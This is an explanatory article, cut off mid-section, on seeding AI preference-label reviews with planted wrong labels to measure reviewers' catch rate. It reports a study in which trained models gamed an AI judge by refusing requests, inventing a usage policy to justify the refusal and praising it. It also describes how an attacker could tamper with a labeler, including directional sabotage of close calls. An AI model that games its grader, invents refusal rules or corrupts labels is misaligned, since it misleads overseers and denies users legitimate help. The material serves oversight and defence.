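# Planting Known Errors to Measure How Often Human Reviewers Catch Wrong AI Labels

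## Spot-checks of AI labels and the purpose of planted errors

A spot-check of AI labels is a human review of a random sample of the labels an AI model has assigned to a dataset. Organisations use spot-checks to support claims such as "if more than 1% of these labels were corrupted, we would almost certainly have found out". Such a claim assumes that the reviewers, who look at each sampled item with its label and accept or reject it, reject the wrong labels they see. To test this assumption, the organisers of the review add planted errors to the queue, which are labels they know to be wrong but leave unmarked. The share of planted errors that reviewers reject estimates the share of real errors they would reject.

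### How a model's judgments become training labels

A label is an answer attached to a piece of data so that a model can learn from it, such as "spam" on an email. Much of the training of chat assistants uses preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same request is better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, people rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion. Second, if several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the preference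 labels directly.

An AI labeler is a model that judges responses in place of a person. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an ordinary language model was given instructions, a text and two candidate responses, sometimes with a few worked examples. In some versions, the model first wrote out its reasoning, which was added to the prompt. The probabilities that its next word would be "1" or "2" then became the preference label. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) says models are used as judges because they provide scalable training signals and reduce dependence on expensive human annotation. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), feedback from people or models remains the main way to train for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

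AI labelers make mistakes that follow patterns. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a basic AI labeler agreed with manual labels on 78% of open-ended factual questions and did notably worse on some other kinds of request. Newer models still have this problem. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) collects findings that model judges favour answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own outputs, and that judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. Running the labeler again does not expose such faults. Lyu and Rahmani cite two judges in commercial use whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (a reliability above 0.95) but severely biased by position. The label also shows little about how it was made, because the labeler returns a verdict and perhaps a rationale, but no separate record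 of intermediate decisions such as whether a request asks for actionable steps.

A model trained against a flawed AI labeler can learn to exploit the flaw. Liu and colleagues showed this in a controlled experiment that treated the verdicts of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They used those verdicts to train smaller judges, trained language models against the judges, and had the strong model score the results. When the judges answered without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising while their scores from the strong model began to fall. When the judges reasoned first, the strong model rated the trained models highly because they had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that justified the refusal, and then praise the refusal as appropriate. One small model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing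 comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. No human graded these comparisons, so the experiment cannot give a rate for real training runs. It does show that even a rare error in a judge can matter, because training steers the model towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

Deliberate tampering is worse. Someone with access to the labeler's instructions or training data could make it prefer answers with a chosen property on a narrow class of requests, without changing its other labels. Lyu and Rahmani point out that in safety training, the label determines whether the developer reinforces a refusal or a substantive answer to a sensitive request. Altering a thousand labels in a hundred thousand would barely change the labeler's average accuracy, so checks for corruption are designed to detect small shares of altered labels.

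### The guarantee for a perfect reviewer

Checking every label would defeat the purpose of using an AI labeler. At three minutes each, 100,000 preference labels would take 5,000 hours to review, while a sample of 299 would take about 15. Financial auditors accept samples for the same reason. The PCAOB oversees audits of US public companies, and its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm of a wrong conclusion.

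The arithmetic of the usual claim is short. Let f, the corrupted share, be the fraction of all the labels that are wrong in the way the check aims to find. The restriction matters, because an ordinary AI labeler disagrees with people quite often: with the 78% agreement in *HRLAIF*, a sample of 299 would contain some 66 disputed labels and no sabotage at all. Draw one label at random, and the chance that it is not corrupted is 1 − f. Draw n labels, and the chance that none of them is corrupted is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. In every other case the sample holds at least one corrupted label, and this happens with probability

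1 − (1 − f)^n.

For a spot-check to have a 95% chance of including a corrupted label at f = 1%, the chance that all n sampled labels are uncorrupted, 0.99^n, must be at most 0.05. That requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is 298.07, so 299 items are enough, with a probability of 95.05%. The required sample size is approximately 3/f, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. The exact number is 59 for a corrupted share of 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If the true share exceeds f, the probability is higher. At 2%, for example, the same 299 items would include a corrupted label 99.8% of the time. The detection guarantee is therefore usually worded as a claimed probability that a spot-check of n items finds at least one corrupted label if the corrupted share is at least f.

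The size of the full data set barely affects how many labels need checking. The formula treats each draw as independent, but a real spot-check never picks the same label twice. For a sample of 299 from 100,000 labels, the exact calculation gives 95.07% instead of 95.05%. A set of ten million labels would need the same 299. The sample has to be random, and nobody who might tamper with the labeler should be able to predict it. Otherwise, the labels in the sample could be the only correct ones.

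This derivation gives the probability that a corrupted label gets into the sample, but organisations quote it as the probability that somebody finds one. It leaves out the chance that a reviewer sees a wrong label and accepts it. The catch rate, s, is the share of wrong labels that reviewers reject when they see them, and the miss rate is 1 − s. The usual guarantee is correct only if s = 1. If s were 0, a review of all 100,000 labels would find no errors. For values in between, the corrected formula replaces f with s × f and gives a weaker guarantee.

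The PCAOB standard distinguishes sampling risk, the risk that a sample misrepresents the whole, from nonsampling risk, which includes the possibility that an auditor examines a document containing a misstatement and fails to recognise it. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk. The standard notes that failing to recognise misstatements would make a procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item. In the wording in force until 15 December 2026, it adds that planning, supervision and sound conduct of the audit practice can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. An organisation that quotes 95% confidence for 299 labels likewise treats the risk of its reviewers missing errors as negligible, usually without having measured it.

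### What planted errors add

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 AI preference labels for training and wants to know whether at least 1% are corrupted. This is a realistic number, since Liu and colleagues drew on 100,000 preference records to train their judges. Reviewers check a random sample of 299 labels. If exactly 1% of the full set is corrupted, it contains 1,000 bad labels, and about three will be in the sample. The organisation also mixes 100 planted errors, unmarked, into the reviewers' queue. Each is a pair whose label names the worse answer as the better one. The reviewers reject 80 of them, so the estimated catch rate is 80%, and a corrupted label that reaches a reviewer has roughly a 20% chance of passing. The reviewers' decisions on the 299 sampled labels could not have given this estimate, because nobody knows which of those labels are wrong.

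A reviewer who rejected every label would have a perfect catch rate but would be useless, so organisers also use control items, whose AI labels they know to be right. These measure the false rejection rate, r, which is the share of correct labels that reviewers reject. Planted errors and control items are both gold items, meaning items whose correct answers are known beforehand and that are used to score workers.

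Without gold items, people tend to read the rejection rate itself as evidence. If reviewers reject three labels out of 299, the natural conclusion is that the labeler is good. But the share of labels that reviewers can be expected to reject is f × s + (1 − f) × r, and very different situations produce the same number:

| Situation | Corrupted share f | Catch rate s | False rejection rate r | Expected rejections |
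|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few corrupted labels, perfect reviewers | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Many corrupted labels, careless reviewers | 5% | 20% | 0% | 1% |
| Very many corrupted labels, reviewers who barely look | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| No corrupted labels, slightly fussy reviewers | 0% | any | 1% | 1% |

The log of rejections gives one equation with three unknowns. A larger sample would make the 1% rejection rate more precise but wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Planted errors supply s, the rate at which reviewers catch wrong labels, and control items supply r, the rate at which they reject correct ones. The only remaining unknown is f, the share of AI labels that are wrong.

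The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a careless review in which a hiring manager looked at some of the candidates whom an automated system had rated "amber" and "rubber-stamped" the rejection of those rated "red". The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person approved them. In a log, the manager's record would look the same as that of a careful reviewer who always agreed with an excellent system. In *Human review*, its guidance on checking AI decisions, the ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method and sample size and to log every decision that a reviewer overrides. One of the guidance's optional measures is a kind of planted error. In "mystery shopping" exercises, the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to make sure that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

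### Origins, and three uses of known answers

People planted known errors before AI labels existed. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed inserting known faults into a program before testing it. If the testers find most of the inserted faults, they have probably found most of the program's own faults too, and Mills used that reasoning to estimate how many remain. He wanted to know how far to trust the testing, and planted labels serve the same purpose in a review.

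In paid crowd work, where platforms hand small tasks to large numbers of workers, tasks with known answers were adopted mainly to judge the workers. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) calls these tasks gold items, or "honey pots", and recommends them for measuring workers' performance and the quality of the data. Hired experts usually wrote them by hand, which the paper calls expensive, slow and prone to error.

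Airports use threat image projection software, which inserts stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' real bags, or shows a complete stored image of a bag containing a weapon, and records whether the screener reports a threat. The screener then learns whether the item was fictional. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration had just begun to install the system, about ten years after the idea arose. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, reported that these images usually appear for 1% to 4% of bags. EU rules, in the January 2020 text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), forbid giving the screener any advance sign that such an image is coming.

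Airports use the same planted images in three ways. One is personnel screening, which means deciding which workers to trust. Some airports reward or penalise staff by their scores, according to Buser and colleagues. The crowd platforms that Abraham and colleagues describe rate workers by their past answers, typically on gold items, so that better workers' answers can count for more. Another use is training. When a screener missed a fictional weapon, the early US machines stopped the conveyor belt and alerted the screener. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which later took over the checkpoints, says in its public account *Threat Image Projection* that the results shape its training programmes. But in May 2016 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that airports had not been sending all their data to the national database, which limited how TSA could use it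 for training.

The remaining use of gold items is to measure how often wrong items get through, which a detection guarantee requires. The measured catch rate has to be accurate in absolute terms, whereas picking out weak workers takes only a ranking, which a test can still provide if it is too easy for everyone by the same margin. Buser and colleagues compared four years of results on projected images at a European airport with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. Screeners with higher scores on the projected images did better in the covert tests, but the hit rate was higher overall on the projected images, and they warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on them to detect 90% of real threats. That gap is tolerable for managing personnel, but in a spot-check of labels it would overstate the catch rate s and therefore the guarantee.

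The uses can also interfere with each other. If the organisation with 100,000 labels breaks down its 80 rejections by reviewer and dismisses the three reviewers who missed the most planted errors, the 80% catch rate no longer describes the group doing the checking. The organisation would need new planted errors to measure the catch rate of those who remain.

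## How planted wrong labels are made

The organisation with 100,000 preference labels needs 100 planted errors. It can reverse labels that experts agree on, reuse the AI labeler's real mistakes, write new errors that resemble those mistakes, or have a model insert errors into good answers and ask experts to confirm them. Each planted label has to be provably wrong, because a reviewer who accepts a reasonable label hasn't made a mistake. It should also be about as hard to catch as the wrong labels it represents. These requirements conflict because the errors that are easiest to prove are often the easiest to notice.

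### Reversed labels, and how to prove a label wrong

The cheapest method is to reverse a correct label. The organisation takes a pair of responses of which experts clearly prefer one, and records the other as the winner. The only expense is the expert judgment. If the AI labeler also writes a rationale, someone has to rewrite it to favour the wrong answer, or the contradiction will reveal that the item was planted. For the same reason, in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), experimenters who planted wrong physics in the guide an AI agent was using to build a simulation also edited any explanatory text that named the affected quantity.

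Reversing a label doesn't reliably create an error when competent people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose someone asks how to remind a friend about an overdue loan, and six in ten experts prefer the tactful reply to the blunt one. A label that marks the blunt reply as better is defensible, so a reviewer who accepts it hasn't missed an error.

Experts disagree about correctness as well as taste. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of correct and flawed answers for research on supervising AI. For one dataset, specialists in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban checked 452 model-written arguments sentence by sentence. A sentence counted as flawed only if at least two specialists objected to it, and as ambiguous if only one did. In the extended version (2025), 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%) were ambiguous. In surgery, at least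 one of the two doctors objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. An organisation that relied on one doctor would have planted hundreds of "errors" that the other doctor considered acceptable.

Planted labels that are actually defensible distort the measured catch rate. If a share d of the planted labels is defensible, and reviewers reject wrong labels at a rate s and defensible ones at a rate a, the measured rate is (1 − d) × s + d × a. With s = 90%, a = 30% and d = 20%, the result is 78%. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well 12 language models find bugs in hardware designs, using a correct and a "buggy" version of each of 120 designs. Every "buggy" version had failed a simulation, but six had failed only because of simulator quirks and were equivalent to the correct versions. Those six, 5% of the "buggy" versions, accounted for half of all the bugs the models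 seemed to miss.

A rule that keeps out defensible labels needs several experts. One workable version accepts a pair if at least five experts, working separately, all choose the same response and all call the difference clear. The experts do not see the AI label or each other's answers, and each sees the two responses in random order. If they work independently, and a share p of all competent experts would choose a given response, the chance that five out of five choose it is p^5. Smaller panels let many contested pairs through:

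| Votes required for the better response | Chance of passing if 95% of experts prefer it | Chance of passing if 70% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 90% | 49% |
| 3 of 3 | 86% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 17% |
| at least 9 of 10 | 91% | 15% |

Allowing one dissenter in a panel of ten experts screens out contested pairs about as well as requiring unanimity among five. It discards fewer clear pairs but needs twice as many experts. Neither rule is enough alone, so the experts should also rate how clear the difference is. Finally, the organisation can show them the best argument for the reversed label and drop the pair if any of them finds the argument reasonable.

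There is some evidence that experts' judgments shift with what they know about the model. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians assessed a GPT-4 model's answers to 319 exam questions chosen to be hard for it. After the first 149, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician assessed the whole set, and their agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%. The agreement rate of the nine others, who split the same questions, did not change. One person's shift on a different batch of questions is weak evidence, but hiding the label has no downside.

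At three minutes per pair, five experts need a combined 25 hours to confirm 100 pairs, not counting the pairs they discard, whereas the spot-check of 299 labels takes about 15 hours. Harder material takes far longer. The clinicians reported a median of 29 minutes per question, and at that pace confirming 100 pairs would take about 240 hours.

Only clear-cut pairs pass the rule, so the catch rate measured on these reversed labels applies to clear-cut errors. It suits a detection guarantee in which f, the share of corrupted labels, counts only labels that experts would call plainly wrong. If the organisation wants f to include every label that a majority of experts would have decided differently, this catch rate will overstate the share of those labels that reviewers catch.

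### Reusing real mistakes

Planted errors are meant to imitate the AI labeler's real mistakes, so using those mistakes directly avoids the question of whether the errors are realistic. Experts check a batch of AI labels, and the labels they overturn under the rule above become planted errors in a later review.

This is slow when clear errors are rare. If 1% of labels are plainly wrong, one expert has to read about 10,000 labels to find 100 of them, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each, and the panel then has to confirm these errors. Many candidates are also discarded. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected real bugs from the histories of five Java programs. Of 1,179 changes that programmers had marked as bug fixes, they kept 357 and discarded those that would not compile, could not be reproduced, or could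 not be separated from unrelated changes. In *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers set aside 97 of 319 medical questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer, so they could not tell whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong.

A less obvious problem is that experts can reuse only the mistakes they notice, and any they miss stay in the data as correct labels. Reviewers would probably miss those mistakes too, so a set built from noticed mistakes is likely to overstate the catch rate. Starting from questions with recorded answers reduces this selection bias. The medical questions came from an exam with an answer key, so the researchers could identify the model's wrong answers without first finding the flaw in its reasoning.

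### Writing errors to match the labeler's

Once experts have collected some real mistakes, they can sort them by kind and write new ones in the same proportions. The proportions matter if reviewers catch some kinds more often than others, and measured catch rates suggest that they do. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of factual slips and 40% of omissions. A planted set with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 65%. But if 80% of the labeler's real mistakes are omissions and the rest are factual slips, reviewers catch only 50% of the real mistakes.

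Experimenters often plant equal numbers of each kind of error because they do not know the real mix. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten research papers and spread evenly over the categories. The experimenters acknowledge that the kinds the systems miss may be more common or more important in real papers, and that nobody checked all 100 errors by hand. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deliberately varied difficulty, using four types of error (general, mathematical, numerical and citation) at three levels from subtle to blatant. The experimenters spread the 12 errors for each paper over three copies so that no copy had an unnatural number. They set the levels within each type, so a "subtle" citation error was not necessarily as hard to find as a "subtle" mathematical one.

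Invented errors can be checked against real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this by cutting off models' reasoning just before the first wrong step and having an error generator produce 10,000 candidate mistakes at that point. Nearly all of the models' real mistakes appeared at least once among the candidates. The generator gave the exact real mistake a probability above 15% in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 30% for gemma-3. These probabilities are more informative, because even a very unlikely mistake can appear once in 10,000 tries. The method needs errors short enough to reproduce exactly, which rules out most errors in long written answers. For those, experts can only compare which kinds of errors occur in the invented and real sets, and how often.

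Skilled writers are the main expense. For the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers asked 20 experts, 17 of whom had relevant doctorates, to turn model-written drafts into wrong solutions that would fool a non-expert with internet access and a calculator. The experts changed 165 of 198 drafts. In 19 cases the researchers had to change the multiple-choice options, most often because the expert could not otherwise write a convincing wrong argument. Instructions like these may make planted errors harder to catch than those a careless labeler makes.

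### Insertion by a model: the FLAWS benchmark

Having a model write the errors saves work, because experts then only have to confirm them. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *FLAWS* to test how well language models find mistakes in research papers. They used 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, reasoning that peer-reviewed papers are less likely to already contain serious mistakes.

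Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 separately followed the same steps to plant errors. The model first listed the claims on which a paper rests, then rewrote one or more passages for each claim so that the claim no longer held. It was instructed to introduce a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. Next, a fresh instance of the same model discarded errors that the new text made plain or that merely repeated a limitation already stated in the paper. The researchers then filtered out easy errors in two ways. One instance of the model judged whether the error was too obvious. Another was told that the paper contained an error and tried to find it, and the researchers discarded the error if that instance found it. Finally, they rebuilt each altered paper as a PDF and kept one error per paper.

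| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removal of invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removal of easy errors | 1,560 | 632 |
| After rebuilding the PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| In the benchmark, one per paper | 448 | 265 |

Xi and colleagues had people check 58 of the insertions, taken from 29 papers that both models had altered. Two of three graduate-level researchers judged each insertion. They agreed every time and found 57 valid. The exception was an error that nobody could have identified from the paper alone. That makes 1.7% of the sample invalid, but the sample is small, and the true share could be as high as about 9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). No person checked the other 655 insertions. The judges also knew which text had been inserted, which made their task easier than choosing the sounder of two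 unmarked versions. An organisation that uses this method for a spot-check needs only about a hundred items, so for every item it should have people compare the original and altered responses side by side without knowing which is which.

Filtering out easy errors suits a benchmark meant to be difficult, but it would spoil a measurement of human reviewers. The filter removes every error that one particular model can find, leaving only those the model misses. Given ten guesses, three models that had inserted no errors (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 and Grok 4) found 25% to 39% of Gemini's errors and 16% to 28% of GPT 5's. Xi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT 5 wrote harder errors or Gemini let more easy ones through its filter. For a spot-check, the organisation should keep easy errors in proportion to how often the AI labeler makes them.

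Using models to write errors can fail in other ways. Some models refused to write false science. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4 corrupted 187 expert solutions to science and finance problems, and only 95 passed a manual review. Reasons for rejection included mistakes in the original solution, explanations too thin to verify, and the model's failure to produce a reasonable error. In four of the 95, the corrupted reasoning still reached the correct answer.

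### Artificial errors as stand-ins for real ones

A planted error may be easier to notice than a natural one because it is the only odd detail in otherwise sound text, or harder because its writer tried to hide it. Software engineers have studied this question for longer than anyone working on AI labels, because they often use artificial faults to check their tests. A program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing a "less than" with a "greater than" or deleting a statement, and the engineers count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, their tests detect.

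In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults that experienced engineers had planted by hand. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases for each of eight programs and measured the share of faults that each set detected. Mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults. The hand-planted faults were harder to detect than the real ones, although the engineers had tried to make them realistic. However, all 38 real faults came from one program, and the hand-planted ones came from seven other, much smaller programs.

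For each of their 357 real faults, Just and colleagues compared how many of some 230,000 mutants a program's tests caught with and without the test that exposes the fault. If adding that test caught further mutants, they called the real fault coupled to the mutants. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled. For another 9%, better rules for making mutants would have helped. The remaining 63 faults, about 17%, had no counterpart that a simple rule could produce, and in 37 of those the programmer had used a wrong algorithm. The equivalent in preference labelling would be a response whose facts are all right but whose approach is unsuited to the request, which swapping a number or a name will never produce.

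They also found that test sets that catch more mutants catch more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that the earlier study had not allowed for size, since larger test sets catch more of both. When they compared sets of equal size on real faults in C and Java programs, the correlation was weak, and fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Still, the sets with the best mutant scores were significantly better at catching real faults than random sets of the same size, so mutants remained useful for improving tests. A typical natural fault also involves more pieces of code than a mutant does, according to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). For deep-learning programs, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reported that nobody had yet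 systematically compared mutants with real faults.

Most of this work concerns automated tests, and much of it examines whether better tests score higher on mutants. Two recent experiments with AI checkers instead measured the share of errors caught, which a detection guarantee depends on. On 42 hardware designs that had both a real bug and a mutant, Mahmud found that the 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). The correct versions were the same in both conditions. He suggests this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a real bug written by a language model is part of code generated to look right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automatic score that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The score withheld all the planted errors of four kinds and 70% to 90% of those of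 four other kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually given.

Neither experiment involved human reviewers, and the size of the gap differs greatly between them. The hand-planted software faults showed a gap in the opposite direction. Applying one fixed correction to every catch rate from planted errors would therefore be wrong. It is better to include some confirmed real mistakes in the same queue and report the two catch rates separately. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and 55% of the real ones, the 55% figure is the safer basis for a guarantee against ordinary mistakes.

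### Errors that an attacker would choose

Ordinary mistakes are a poor guide to sabotage, because someone who tampers with an AI labeler chooses which labels to corrupt and will prefer the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss. If reviewers catch 95% of one kind of error, 90% of another and 55% of a third, they will catch 80% of a planted set with equal numbers of each, but only 55% of the errors made by an attacker who uses just the third kind. The organisation should therefore record the catch rate for each kind of error and base any claim about sabotage on the lowest rate.

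To cover these kinds, it can ask a separate team to play the attacker. The team picks a goal, such as making the trained model recommend one company's products, refuse legitimate questions on some topic, or prefer code with a certain security weakness. It then writes labels that serve the goal, with plausible rationales, and the expert panel confirms that the labels are wrong. The errors have to be concentrated in the requests the attack would target. If 2% of requests concern the chosen topic, only about two of 100 errors planted at random would fall on it, too few to estimate how often reviewers catch them. Models can help write persuasive errors. According to Recchia and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky" model in 2024 to produce incorrect but convincing solutions.

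Planted errors cannot represent one kind of attack, in which the attacker changes only close decisions, always in the same direction. For example, the attacker could choose the answer that mentions a given company whenever two answers are about equally good. Each label would be defensible, so the panel would rightly refuse to certify any of them as wrong. Detecting such an attack requires comparing many labels, for instance by counting how often answers with the favoured property are chosen in close pairs. The catch rate for single labels does not measure this kind of detection.

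The labeler whose work is under review must not write the planted errors. If somebody has tampered with it, it could produce only crude errors, which reviewers would reject, making the measured catch rate misleadingly high. Having experts confirm that each planted label is wrong would not reveal this, because they could do so without noticing which kinds of error are missing. Even a labeler that nobody has tampered with is unsuitable, because the errors it can write on request are mostly ones it can recognise, while its real mistakes are labels it judged to be right. Xi and colleagues were wary of a similar bias when they ranked the models in FLAWS, so they left out results in which the same model had both inserted the errors and searched for them. A model from another developer is a better choice, although models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. Nobody with access to the labeler's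 instructions or training data should choose or see the planted items.

### Control items and programmatic gold

Control items have to resemble the planted errors in everything except correctness. If the planted errors are about medicine and the control items are about cooking, a difference in rejection rates may be due to the subject. The closest match is the same pair with its correct label. The organisation shows the reversed version to some reviewers and the correct version to others, so nobody sees both. Mahmud used this design with code, giving each model one version at a time. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs, slightly more than Claude Haiku 5.5, so it would have looked like the better checker if the test had left out the correct versions. But it also rejected 59% of the correct designs, against 2% for Haiku.

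Reviewers can also reject a wrong label for the wrong reason, which is a smaller version of the same problem. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs in Mahmud's test but correctly explained only 41%. Asking human reviewers for a short reason with each rejection would show when they do this, though it would take some extra time.

A control item needs the same proof as a planted error, so an AI label that nobody has challenged is not enough. In Mahmud's set, all 12 models rejected one "correct" design, and inspection showed that its specification did not match its reference solution. Researchers testing the database score ran 480 correct answers through it unchanged, and it withheld between a third and two-fifths of them. Its withholding of 43.7% of the real errors is therefore hardly better than withholding answers at random. Control items should also go through whatever rewriting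 the planted errors go through, because reviewers could otherwise use differences in style to spot the tests.

Once experts have confirmed that a set of items is correct, a program can turn them into planted errors in bulk by applying fixed rules, such as reversing a label, changing a date or removing a necessary warning. Gold items made this way are called programmatic gold. They cost almost nothing each, and the designers decide how many of each kind they want. The test of the database score used 60 errors of each of eight kinds. Where an error changed the database query, the researchers ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so that the text matched the error.

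A rule does not always produce a wrong label. Papadakis and colleagues note that some mutated programs behave exactly like the original, and that no general procedure can identify them all, so people have to remove them by hand. Similarly, changing a date may not affect which answer is better. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used an automatic validator to check each inserted error and retried failed insertions with the same type of error. Experts should still examine a random sample of the generated items. If they examine 59 and find them all valid, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the batch are invalid, provided they would recognise an invalid item.

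## Catch rates measured when people check AI output

Several research groups have run tests much like the one the organisation with 100,000 labels is planning. The researchers showed crowd workers, teachers, programmers or doctors AI output they had chosen because it was wrong, and recorded how participants responded. The share of errors people caught ranges from under 10% to over 80%, and most of that range appears between different errors in the same study.

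### Wrong emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the test that most resembles a spot-check of labels, in *Bias in the Loop*. They paid 2,784 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions along its value chain.

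The researchers wrote these figures by hand, without AI, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of data. Experts had already worked out the right values in two rounds. Each participant checked ten tables, with the rules for a valid figure at the bottom of every screen. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. The other seven, four wrong and three correct, were the same for everyone, and the main results use only these.

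Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that appeared in the table but belonged to another year or scope. They corrected 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. A participant can find the first two kinds by comparing the sentence with the table, while the third takes some understanding of emissions accounting. An equal mix of digit, year, scope and rule errors would give a catch rate of about 67%, which doesn't match the rate for any of them. The study used only ten tables, so each percentage rests on very few items, and a different rule error might have been much easier or harder to catch.

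One table, from BlackBerry's report, contained a correct figure, but 79% of participants rejected it. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. The 21% accuracy on this table therefore corresponds to a 79% false rejection rate, not a 21% catch rate.

Beck and colleagues also tested whether the design of the task changes these rates. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more wrong ones but also falsely rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was higher, 68% against 66%, but a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics showed no difference. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the fall in the catch rate. The same could happen if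 reviewers of labels had to give a reason only when they rejected one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct them. Asking for a short reason with every decision would also make accepting and rejecting take equal effort.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Half the participants could earn £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best on a hard task. Participants who began with three wrong figures in a row were also no better at catching wrong figures afterwards than those who began with three correct ones.

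Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics caught more errors and wrongly rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, even after the regression allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not answered the questions performed about as well as the AI-friendly half of those who had. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain the difference. Beck and colleagues warn that favourable attitudes may lead AI researchers to overlook errors, which is a concern for AI developers who check labels with their own staff.

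The study had no condition in which people read the tables without an AI suggestion, so it is unclear whether participants accepted the rule errors because they deferred to the AI or because they would have made the same mistakes alone. The cause does not affect a detection guarantee, because the formula uses only the catch rate, but it matters to an organisation that wants to raise that rate. Reviewers who defer to the AI could record their own answer before they see the label, whereas those who misapply the rules need training.

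### Marks from an AI or a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the word "AI" itself changes how people check. They showed the same wrong mark to 1,339 teachers in Greece, telling some that a colleague had given it and others that an AI grading system had. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

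The researchers kept the mark at 5 and changed the student's work. In the harsh condition, four of the five answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8 and the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient condition, only one answer was correct, so a fair mark was 2 and the 5 was three points too high. The researchers measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one.

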